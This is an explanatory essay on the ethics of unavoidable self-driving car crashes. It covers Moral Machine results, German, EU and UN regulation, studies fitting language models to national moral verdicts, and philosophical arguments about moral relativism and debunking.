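Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, Commission member Christoph Lütge applies the rule to a car that must hit either a child or an older person. He says the car should not decide by age, because human dignity is inviolable.

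German verdicts differ from rule 9 because respondents in Germany, as in every other country, usually spared the young. But someone who saves the child when forced to choose may still support the rule, so the verdicts don't show that most Germans oppose it.

### Whether numbers count

The Ethics Commission found it much harder to decide whether a car should save the larger group. Under Rule 9, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but offsetting victims against one another is forbidden.

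The argument for counting lives is based on each person's risk before anyone knows who will be in the crash. Suppose a car will kill five people if it goes straight and one other person if it swerves, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of dying is 5/6 if the car goes straight and 1/6 if it swerves. Everyone therefore has a reason to want cars that swerve, including the eventual victim. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed.

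The argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally. Suppose the five are nearly always passengers in a minibus, and the one is nearly always a cyclist. Cars that swerve would then make minibus passengers safer and cyclists less safe, so a cyclist would have no reason to agree to the programming. Real traffic probably contains many such patterns, so the condition is hard to meet.

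The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It cited a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on hijacked planes, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. It was more open to counting lives when everyone is already in danger, for example if a car is sliding towards three people and can steer so that it hits only one. The members didn't reach a consensus on such cases and called for more research.

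Moral Machine respondents made no such exception for people who were safe until the car swerved. In every country they usually spared the larger group, and they had only a very weak preference for staying on course. The Commission's position therefore also conflicts with their preference for sparing more people, at least when saving the larger group means steering into someone who was not in danger.

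The report is also hard to apply to passengers. It describes a car on a hillside road that can either hit several children or drive over a cliff. According to the Commission, nobody should have to sacrifice their own life for others just because they are using a car. But under rule 9, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. These two principles seem to conflict if the only alternative to driving over the cliff is hitting a child on the pavement.

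### Germany's 2021 law

In July 2021, Germany made part of this advice binding. The Autonomous Driving Act, as summarised in English by the Library of Congress (2021), requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to human life. If the car can't avoid endangering someone, the system must not give anyone's life more or less weight because of personal characteristics.

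The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill in which the government explained its reasons, gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. It doesn't mention social status, but these are only examples, so the ban presumably also covers favoring executives over homeless people. The government based its approach on the constitution's protection of human dignity and the right to life. It decided against separate rules for individual dilemmas because no list of them could be complete.

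The Act leaves out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. It doesn't require a car to save the larger group, but it doesn't clearly forbid this either, because the size of a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it.

These provisions have had little practical effect so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, reports that the 2021 Act is still the legal basis for driverless vehicles, which may operate only in approved areas. Many German cities are testing them in public transport, but few of these vehicles are in regular use. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had sold cars with a lower level of automation, in which the driver must take over when asked, but both announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering it because of high costs and low demand.

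### European Union rules

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report to the European Commission by an independent group of experts, made recommendations on matters including road safety, fairness and responsibility. The recommendations had no legal force. Jean-François Bonnefon had also co-written the main Moral Machine paper.

Binding EU rules followed two years later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, which a manufacturer needs to sell a fully automated model across the EU. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the car must not weigh people by personal characteristics or put passengers' lives above those of people outside the car. The regulation doesn't forbid the reverse, so a manufacturer could apparently give pedestrians priority over passengers.

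Another provision requires cars to take the vulnerability of road users into account. This fits Krügel and Uhl's finding that people want cars to allow for how easily cyclists are hurt. A car can do this while valuing every life equally, because the same impact is more likely to kill a cyclist than someone in a van.

If an impact had a 30% chance of killing an 80-year-old and a 10% chance of killing a 30-year-old, a car that minimized expected deaths would steer towards the 30-year-old. Most Moral Machine verdicts favour sparing the younger person. The regulation doesn't make clear whether steering this way would count as weighing people by a personal characteristic. It gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, which suggests that "vulnerable" refers to how people travel, not how old or frail they are.

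The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), leaves all these provisions unchanged. It keeps the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, except for cars that park themselves. The ban on weighing personal characteristics is therefore in force but applies to small fleets.

The table compares the nine worldwide preferences with the German Act and the EU regulation.

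| Moral Machine respondents favoured | German and EU law |
|---|---|
| humans over pets | human life comes first |
| more lives over fewer | no explicit rule |
| the young over the old | forbidden |
| lawful over unlawful pedestrians | unclear |
| higher over lower status | presumably forbidden |
| the fit over the less fit | forbidden |
| females over males | forbidden |
| pedestrians over passengers | the EU forbids putting passengers first |
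| staying on course over swerving | no explicit rule |

The entry for lawful pedestrians is unclear because crossing on red is an action, and arguably not a personal characteristic. A manufacturer could try to argue that its car may give a jaywalker less protection. It would then have to reconcile this with the duty to give the highest priority to protecting human life, which makes no exception for people who break traffic rules.

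### Standards of careful driving

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This general standard doesn't settle whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable, but the safety principles could add more specific rules.

Japan's transport ministry published a safety guideline in 2018 under which automated vehicles should not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury or death. This standard does not cover the Moral Machine's dilemmas, because someone dies in them whatever the car does. Japan has allowed driverless services with a permit since April 2023.

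In guidance issued in 2016, federal regulators in the United States asked manufacturers to deal openly with ethical conflicts, such as those between the safety of passengers and that of other road users. The regulators dropped the topic when they replaced the guidance a year later. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, while the states make most of the rules about driving.

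In 2021, a Chinese government committee published ethical norms for AI, under which developers should avoid bias and discrimination. The norms are not specific to cars and don't explain how to apply this principle in a crash.

### The United Nations rules

Countries have recently agreed on much more detailed common rules. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to prevent a patchwork of national rules.

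The agreement relies on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The agreement sets no single score that every car must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also test their systems in simulations, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them once they are in use.

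A safety case can succeed without settling how a car should distribute risk. Awad and colleagues' two programs lead to the same number of deaths, but most of the dead are passengers under one and cyclists under the other. Under a test of overall risk, the two programs would count as equally safe.

China, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led work on the UN regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Their governments agreed on how to show that a car is safe, even though they include members of both the Western and Eastern clusters, whose verdicts differ. They might not have agreed on whom a car should spare.

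The rules come in two versions because not all countries belong to the same UN agreement. The United States and China take part in the agreement on global technical regulations. Each country in it must consider adopting these regulations into its own law but can decide not to. The EU countries, the United Kingdom and Japan also belong to an older agreement, under which countries that apply a regulation recognise one another's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the older agreement's version of the rules as number 185.

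### What manufacturers have said

Manufacturers have said little about unavoidable crashes, and some of their statements conflict. In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told a magazine that the company's cars would save the people inside, because those were the lives a car could be most sure of saving. Daimler, which then owned the brand, responded that neither programmers nor cars were entitled to weigh human lives. A 2022 German decree forbids driverless cars to prioritize protecting their passengers over other people. Some lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule".

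Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project until 2016, said its cars would try hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then stationary objects. This order depends on how exposed people are, not on who they are. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the same project, said the answer to dilemmas about whom to spare was almost always to brake hard.

These were remarks to journalists and audiences about early systems, so they are weak evidence of what today's cars do. No major manufacturer appears to have published a rule for choosing between people.

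### How national rules shift risk

A self-driving car already has to behave differently in different countries. The EU regulation requires it to follow the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. In most of the United States, for example, a car may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in Germany only where a sign or signal allows it. The American rule saves drivers time but adds some risk for pedestrians crossing on green.

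Jaywalking laws also vary. Germany fines pedestrians who cross on red, while Britain has no general jaywalking offence. Since 2023, police in California have been allowed to stop jaywalkers only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. Where people can legally cross almost anywhere, developers have more reason to program cars to slow down in case someone crosses.

A lower speed can prevent a pedestrian from being hurt. Suppose someone steps into the road 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second.

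| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | about 9 metres | the car stops in time |
| 50 km/h | about 21 metres | the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h |

A country that makes cars slow down where people cross protects pedestrians but makes journeys longer. The rule doesn't require the car to determine a pedestrian's age or status, or whether she had a right to cross.

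Drivers in Germany must slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help, to avoid endangering them. A driverless car must follow this rule too, even though the 2021 Act forbids it to weigh lives by age in an unavoidable crash. The two rules are compatible because taking extra care near a child doesn't require the car to endanger someone else. The traffic rule protects both children and older people, whereas Moral Machine respondents had to choose between them.

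Countries also differ on who is liable for injuries. Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, a vehicle's holder, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even without being at fault. The German parliament's research service reports that this still applies to driverless cars, so that victims don't go uncompensated. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. In most American states, an injured pedestrian usually has to prove that someone was negligent or that the car was defective.

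China has a rule in between. If a driver is not at fault in a collision with a pedestrian, the driver's side pays at most 10% of the loss. A jaywalker who loses 100,000 yuan in a crash that the driver could not have prevented can receive up to 10,000 yuan under this rule, but nothing under a system based purely on fault. A company that has to pay for such accidents has a financial reason to make its cars more cautious around jaywalkers.

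Chinese law gives a jaywalker some compensation even when the driver did nothing wrong, although respondents in China strongly favoured sparing lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers. A country's laws can therefore serve aims, such as looking after injured people, that don't show up in its Moral Machine verdicts.

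## Can language models be fitted to each country's verdicts?

No country appears to make self-driving cars follow its people's verdicts, but researchers have tried to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, match the verdicts of each country. The most developed method brings a model's answers somewhat closer to those of a given country. Much of the gain seems to come from making the answers less extreme, which would bring them closer to people's answers almost anywhere. Asking in the local language, or telling the model which country it is in, does little to improve the match.

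### From pictures to text

Researchers test a language model by describing the two outcomes of each dilemma in words and asking it to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". After thousands of random dilemmas, they can calculate the model's nine AMCEs and their distance from the human AMCEs, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models, all now old. A version of GPT-4 came closest to the worldwide human answers, at a distance of 0.6, while some small open models were about 2.0 away. Many models favoured the same groups as people did, but more strongly. GPT-4 spared humans over pets, and larger groups over smaller ones, in more than 95% of cases, compared with about 80% for people. Updates didn't reliably bring models closer to the human answers, and one small Llama model's distance rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between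 versions.

Larger models tend to come closer to human verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* tested 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025, and found that a tenfold increase in size went with a 21% shorter distance from those verdicts. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

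These studies compare models only with the worldwide average, and a larger model could move closer to that average without moving closer to Japan's answers.

### Scores for 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) compares models with individual countries. Its benchmark, MultiTP, uses 460 dilemmas written in English and translated into 107 languages with Google Translate. It covers six of the Moral Machine's nine preferences, leaving out lawfulness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course.

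Many models refuse to choose between people, so the researchers wrote the start of the answer, up to the words "it should save", and let the model finish it. This removes the option of equal treatment, as the Moral Machine did for its visitors. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options, because models can favour whichever comes first.

The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six percentages and the human ones, each written as a number from 0 to 1. The largest possible score is √6, or about 2.45. A model that is off by almost 25 percentage points on every preference scores 0.6. Of the 19 models, all from before 2025, only three scored lower than that, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.

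The example below shows an odd property of the score. The first column gives human percentages based on the rounded worldwide AMCEs that Ahmad and Takemoto report, and the other two are for invented models.

| Spares | People | Model that tosses a coin | Model that always sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| the larger group | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| the young | 75% | 50% | 100% |
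| higher status | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| the fit | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| women | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| **Misalignment** | | **0.53** | **0.79** |

The model with no moral preferences gets the better score and would probably have ranked among the best in MultiTP. The model that agrees with most people on every question does much worse because it never sides with the minority. GPT-4o Mini had the worst score of the 19 models largely because it, too, chose the same side almost every time.

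So a model can score poorly even if its verdicts match those of a country's majority, and it can score better without having learned anything about the country.

MultiTP also converts scores for languages into scores for countries. Where people in a country speak several languages, Jin and colleagues average the scores, weighted by the number of speakers. They don't distinguish between dialects, so they use the same Spanish answers from a model for both Spain and Mexico. The Moral Machine put those two countries in different clusters, so the same answers can't match both.

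The researchers expected models to do worse in less widely spoken languages but found no consistent pattern. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, and its scores in Icelandic and Maltese were close to its English score. An earlier version of the project, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* (Jin, 2024), had instead reported weaker agreement with people in languages such as Hindi and Somali.

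### Asking in the local language

The simplest way to fit a model to a country is to ask the question in the country's language and change nothing else, and this does change the answers. In MultiTP, Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over pets in most languages, but did so less consistently in a group of languages that includes Georgian and Filipino. In Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference for sparing fit people.

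There is little sign that differences in a model's answers between languages follow the values of the people who speak them. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the model's answers, English was grouped with Finnish and Chinese, although the Moral Machine's clusters separate the United States from China. Hungarian was grouped with Kazakh and Uyghur.

Research on other moral questions also suggests that language is a poor stand-in for country. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models, including some from 2026, in six languages. One of their data sets contains judgments by native speakers of each language, so no language has the advantage of being the original. The models' accuracy scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

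Native speakers of some languages may agree less among themselves, which would make their judgments harder to predict and could explain part of this gap. But the models' reasoning also seemed to vary little between languages. When Farid and colleagues analysed their best model's explanations, arguments about consequences dominated in every language except Hindi.

"The local language" can also mean two things, because a model can read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the input and reasoning languages separately, using English and Chinese. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

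Across nine models, changing the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the dilemma shifted them by 3.5. The same user in China could therefore get different verdicts on the same question depending on which language the model reasons in.

A language might still carry traces of the conditions its speakers live in. Moral Machine respondents were more tolerant of jaywalkers where the rule of law was weak, and a model trained on texts from such places might pick up a similar attitude. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested this idea with six leading models and nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The models rated how acceptable acts such as bribery and tax evasion were.

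Differences between languages didn't follow differences between institutions when the dilemmas named the failing institution directly. The languages diverged more on dilemmas that only hinted at the failing institution than on ordinary personal conflicts, but the correlation with institutional quality was weak and not statistically significant (0.158). It became clearer only in an exploratory analysis that excluded Chinese, so the link remains unproven.

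### Naming the country or assigning a persona

Researchers can also tell the model whom to imitate. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) began each dilemma with a line such as "You are Japanese" and an instruction to answer accordingly. It tested three models, now old, with ten Western and ten Eastern nationalities. The table shows the distances between the models' AMCEs and those of humans.

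| | No persona | Western personas | Eastern personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

The distances are shorter with a persona, but they are measured against different groups. The model was compared with people worldwide when it had no persona, and with people in the persona's region when it had one. To isolate the effect of the Eastern personas, we would also need to know how far the model was from Eastern respondents without them.

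Personas also exaggerate differences between people. GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, a much larger gap than Kim and colleagues found between conservative and progressive people. As a progressive, GPT-4o also reversed its preference for people of higher status, which no group of Moral Machine respondents did.

A national persona could exaggerate in the same way, especially if the model has a distorted or stereotyped picture of the country. Powdthavee cites research in which models overestimated the moral concern of Western populations and underestimated that of others. He also cites a finding that leading models' moral answers in Mandarin were closer to Western than to Chinese opinion, and that a Chinese persona barely changed this.

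Describing a country's values to the model doesn't seem to help much either. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) gave Microsoft's Phi-4 model a paragraph on each country's values, based on the World Values Survey. Its average misalignment across 20 countries fell from 0.454 to 0.452.

### A panel of personas

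Dao-Sy and colleagues got better results with a method they call DISCA, which treats a country as a small survey panel. It leaves the model itself unchanged and uses the human verdicts only to score the results. For each dilemma, it works as follows:

1. The researchers use the World Values Survey to write four personas in the local language: a young, a middle-aged and an older resident, and one for the country as a whole.
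2. The model answers without a persona and then as each of the four. The software records how strongly it leans towards each option.
3. The average of the four leanings becomes the starting point for the decision.
4. The software looks for a small adjustment that no persona would strongly object to. It searches twice and keeps less of the adjustment the more the two results differ, which tends to happen when the personas disagree.
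5. After the first 50 dilemmas, the software also mixes in a running average of its earlier decisions for that country.

The team tested seven open models on MultiTP dilemmas in 20 countries. Misalignment fell by 10% to 24% for six of the models and by 3% for the smallest. Phi-4 had the largest drop, from 0.454 to 0.346, but it was still off by about 14 points on a typical preference, twice the gap between the United States and China on sparing the young.

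The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worst. It started at 0.849 and ended at 0.668, although the team ran a compressed version, which may have hurt its score. Even after the correction, its six preferences on average did not correlate with those of people in the same country. The correction moved the model's numbers closer to the human ones but did not reproduce which preferences people hold most strongly.

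The researchers switched off the steps one at a time to find out which ones help. Nearly all the gain came from averaging the personas and the running average. The adjustment in step 4, which gives the method its name, was tiny, and leaving it out slightly improved the average score of all seven models.

The running average is a strange way to represent a country, because it mixes all six preferences. By the last of the 310 dilemmas, it makes up 93% of the decision, so the model's answers about a dog and an executive depend mostly on the same number. The average may help largely because it makes the answers less extreme. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that the misalignment score rewards moderation, and that simply making the model less decisive would achieve part of the gain, if one can use the human data to decide by how much.

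The most revealing test replaced each country's profile with that of a random country or the most distant one. Misalignment rose by at most 0.003 for one model and by about 0.02 for another. If the method worked mainly by capturing what is distinctive about Japan or Brazil, swapping their profiles should have raised misalignment much more.

This result makes sense given how similar countries are. The United States and China differ by 7 percentage points on sparing the young. Two countries that differed by that much on all six preferences would be only 0.17 apart (0.07 × √6), half of Phi-4's remaining distance from a typical country. Models this far from people everywhere can improve a lot without getting better at telling countries apart.

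### How stable the scores are

How closely a model matches human verdicts can depend on details that have nothing to do with morality, such as the wording of the question. Jin and colleagues reworded dilemmas in five ways and put them to two Llama models in 14 languages. In about 76% of cases, at least four of the five wordings produced the same answer. In the rest, no more than three did.

The way researchers read a model's answer can affect its score as much as the method they are testing. Dao-Sy and colleagues found that unadjusted Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.468 when they ran it separately and 0.403 when they ran it alongside the personas (lower is better). With DISCA it scored 0.395, an improvement of 16% over the first baseline and 2% over the second. DISCA beat the second baseline in only 10 of the 20 countries, no better than chance.

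Refusals cause another problem. When Jin and colleagues modified four open models to refuse less often, the models' answers came closer to human ones. But refusing to choose between a man and a woman is arguably closer to what Bigman and Gray's participants wanted than choosing either one, and a benchmark that removes refusals can't score it that way.

A fair test would report scores for several wordings, a coin toss and the wrong country's profile. A gain that disappears in any of these comparisons is not evidence that the model has learned a country's values.

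### From crash verdicts to social robots

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* applies national verdicts to robots that must decide whom to help first. In one scenario, a hotel robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In others, a companion robot can comfort either a child or a grandparent, and a rehabilitation robot can give a session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. The audit tested four models on nine scenarios in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, using four kinds of prompt and 100 trials of each combination, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

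The expected behaviour is based on relative scores from the public results map, so the audit checks only the order of the countries. The preference for sparing more lives is strongest in the United States, followed by Mexico, China and Japan, in that order, so a well-fitted robot should favour the larger group most often in the United States and least often in Japan.

The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the countries two at a time:

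τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose a model helps the larger group first in 95% of trials for the United States, 90% for Mexico, 92% for China and 80% for Japan. Of the six pairs of countries, only Mexico and China are in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If a model always helped the larger group, all six pairs would be tied and τ would be 0.

Across all the tests, τ was 0.086, so the models' answers hardly followed the national scores. Mistral Large did best with 0.315. In more than half of the combinations of model, country, scenario and prompt, the model gave the same answer in all 100 trials. Telling the model that it was in a certain country and serving local people made no difference on average.

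Only one kind of prompt consistently helped, raising τ to 0.319. It included examples of how people in the country tend to decide. The researchers wrote these examples to match the scores they were testing for. This shows that models can follow a hint about the expected answer, but a company could use the method only if it already knew what people in each country wanted. Even with the hints, the models followed the national order less often on group size than with a plain prompt.

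Verdicts about fatal crashes probably can't support this use. Ng and Kasneci's audit relies on the assumption that countries keep the same order when the question changes from whom to spare to whom to help first. They say they can't verify this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. One reason to spare a child in a crash is that she has more of her life ahead of her, but this has no bearing on whether she or her grandfather should have company through a bad night. Countries that differ on whom to spare may well agree on whom to help first, just as Krügel and Uhl found wide agreement about everyday risks on the road.

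The models' answers also varied with the situation. When answering in Chinese, they mostly favoured the younger person in care scenarios and the older person in public services, where one scenario involved an older adult with chronic health problems. A sensible person might do the same, but a single national score for age can't show how preferences change with the situation.

The status scenarios are even harder to defend. Mexico has a fairly high score for sparing people of higher status, so a robot there that gives the session to the homeless patient counts as a mismatch. Yet Moral Machine visitors who could choose equal treatment on a slider mostly did so for status, and a clinic would presumably decide by medical need. Ng and Kasneci stress that the scores only describe populations, and that rights and anti-discrimination law may override them. If so, a mismatch isn't a fault until someone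 has shown that the score is a good guide to the task.

Another weakness of the design is that the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status were always option A, and models can favour the first option. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by lowering all the percentages by the same amount, which hardly changed the results. That check can't detect a bias that is stronger in some languages than in others.

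The audit's most useful finding, which doesn't depend on the Moral Machine, is how much models differ in the English status scenarios. DeepSeek R1 helped the person of higher status first in 3% of trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so in 90%. Both models are now old, but a hospital choosing between their successors would want to know about such a difference whatever its patients' nationality. To find out what people in each country expect robots to do in these situations, researchers could ask them directly and let them answer that neither person should have priority.

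### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows limited adaptation to local norms. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, localization can change "guidelines", which are defaults that users can also change, such as the tone of an answer. It can override stricter rules only where the law requires it, so the average opinions of a country's people aren't enough to change those rules.

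Dao-Sy and colleagues also warn against using their method for decisions about individuals in areas such as health care, education and hiring, and against inferring anyone's values from their nationality. They say a system should follow a user's own preferences, when it has them, instead of the national profile.

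## Do the differences reflect values or bias?

The published Moral Machine data can't show how much of a gap between two countries comes from different values. Prejudice probably explains the preference for executives, and leniency towards jaywalkers may come from different conditions on the road. The weight people give to youth and old age is the most likely to reflect a real difference in values. The distinction matters for policy. *From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019) argues that preferences should shape the design of self-driving cars only after screening for bias.

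### Four explanations of the same gap

Suppose respondents spare an executive over a homeless person in 70% of cases in one country and 60% in another. The difference has at least four possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What might be happening | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement bias | The first country's respondents were unusually rich for their country | The gap shrinks with better samples and wording | Put a neutrally worded question to random samples in both countries |
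| Difference of circumstance | People in the first country believe that more families depend on each executive | The gap shrinks when everyone judges the same facts | Say in the dilemma that nobody depends on either person |
| Moral bias | People in the first country look down on the homeless | People disown the verdict when they see what drove it | Ask whether they would approve of a rule that puts executives first, even if they might be the homeless person |
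| Real difference in values | People in the first country believe that rank deserves deference | The gap survives the other tests, and people apply the principle even at their own expense | Run all the other tests and see what is left |

Researchers could run these tests in sequence. Suppose the 10-point gap falls to 7 with random samples and neutral wording, to 5 when the dilemma states the facts, and to 2 when respondents have thought about the general rule. Measurement would then account for 3 points, circumstance for 2 and moral bias for 3, which leaves 2 for values. The split might differ if the tests ran in another order. The last 2 points could also reflect a bias that nobody tested for, so researchers always infer a difference in values partly by elimination.

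Moral bias is the hardest of these to test for, because someone has to decide what counts as a bad reason. A researcher who treats every preference for saving high-status people as prejudice has already assumed an egalitarian morality. It is safer to judge respondents by their own standards, by asking whether they accept the rule that their verdicts imply. But this test misses any bias that people endorse, such as open contempt for homeless people.

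No published study appears to have run the whole sequence in countries from all three clusters.

### From moral diversity to relativism

Some philosophers think that moral differences between cultures show more than what people happen to believe. Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, applies their best-known argument to self-driving cars. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Cultures hold conflicting moral beliefs about many things, including whom a car should spare.
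2. If the same moral truths hold for everyone, at least one side in each conflict is mistaken.
3. It is implausible that whole cultures are so widely mistaken about morality.
4. A better explanation is that each culture has its own moral truth.
5. Relativism is therefore probably correct.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation of the disagreement would defeat it. Pölzler says its defenders still have to show that the disagreements are really about morality, that universalists can't explain them as mistakes, and that relativism explains them better than nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths.

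The Moral Machine results support the argument less than the three clusters suggest. Respondents in every country usually spared the young and the larger group, so the majorities don't conflict on those questions. Pölzler's example, a choice between a boy crossing on red and an adult crossing on green, is more promising, but the national averages don't show whether majorities disagree about it.

The claim that cultures can't be widely mistaken is also open to doubt. Whole cultures have been wrong about what causes disease, and nobody concludes that each had its own medical truth. Relativists need a reason to think morality is different. A common answer is that scientific disputes tend to end when people get better evidence and reason more carefully, while many moral disputes would continue even then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls such disagreements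 "radical". How many moral disagreements are radical is mostly a question of fact, and philosophers have done surprisingly little research on it.

### Explaining disagreement away

Universalists reply that much moral disagreement isn't radical, because it doesn't come from a clash of basic values. Richard Boyd points to disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because one believes that it deters murder and the other doesn't.

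Other universalists, including Michael Huemer, cite partiality and irrationality as causes of moral disagreement. People have a motive to reject a moral view that condemns something they do or profit from, as slave owners did. This could also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about chemistry, where most people have less at stake.

David Brink adds that many people have never reflected systematically on their moral beliefs. They may hold principles that contradict each other, or that contradict their verdict on a particular case, without noticing. This reply applies especially to Moral Machine visitors, because they clicked through 13 dilemmas in a few minutes.

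John Doris and Alexandra Plakias responded with an example they thought would be hard to explain away. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett had studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many settlers in the South descended from herders in places such as Scotland. Herders' animals were easy to steal, so a reputation for violent revenge helped deter thieves.

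Northerners and Southerners don't seem to disagree about what an insult is or what a punch does, and neither side is obviously irrational. Doris and Plakias therefore tentatively suggested that the disagreement would survive under ideal conditions. Brink's reply has not been ruled out, because Cohen and Nisbett did not test whether Southerners would keep their view after making it consistent with everything else they believe.

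Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser doubted that the evidence about honor could settle the question, and proposed a different case. Hauser and a colleague had found that people in a rural Mayan community in Mexico, unlike most people studied elsewhere, did not treat harming someone by acting as worse than harming them by failing to act. A disagreement over whether such a basic distinction matters at all is harder to explain by self-interest or factual mistakes. But Fraser and Hauser called the case only a better starting point, since both the community's members and people elsewhere might still change their minds on reflection.

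Even if some disagreement is radical, relativism isn't the only explanation. John Mackie, a nihilist, argued that moral codes reflect ways of life. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. This account doesn't rely on moral truths, local or universal, so it supports relativism no more than it supports nihilism. To show that relativism does better, Pölzler cites surveys in which many more people said that both sides in a moral disagreement can be right than said that only one side or neither can. These surveys are evidence of what people mean by moral words, but much weaker evidence that what people say with those words is true.

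### When a belief's cause counts against it

In philosophy, a debunking argument needs two premises: that a certain cause produced a belief, and that this cause has no connection with whether the belief is true. If both premises hold, the belief loses its support, though it could still be true by luck. Suppose you believe that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, and then discover that you got the number from a novelist who made it up. You no longer have a reason to believe it, because the novelist would have written the same number whatever the population was.

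Applied to moral beliefs, this means that an intuition can count as evidence until someone shows that it comes from a bad source. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue that intuitions about cases can support a moral view or a policy unless they turn out to come from prejudice. They also cite research in which people's answers to trolley cases changed with their mood, which has nothing to do with whom one ought to save.

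Showing that a belief has a social cause isn't enough to debunk it. People in countries with good schools are more likely to believe that germs cause disease, but this is no reason to doubt the belief, because schools teach it on good evidence. Similarly, a correlation between verdicts and institutions isn't enough to debunk the verdicts. That would also require showing that the institutions shape people's judgments in a way that has nothing to do with good reasons.

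Some philosophers use disagreement to debunk moral beliefs much more widely. If people who reason in the same way reach opposite conclusions, then even those who happen to be right could easily have been wrong. For example, a respondent who strongly favours the young might have favoured them less if she had grown up in another country. One difficulty for this argument is that its defenders have to say what counts as reasoning "in the same way", and how easily someone could have been wrong and still count as knowing.

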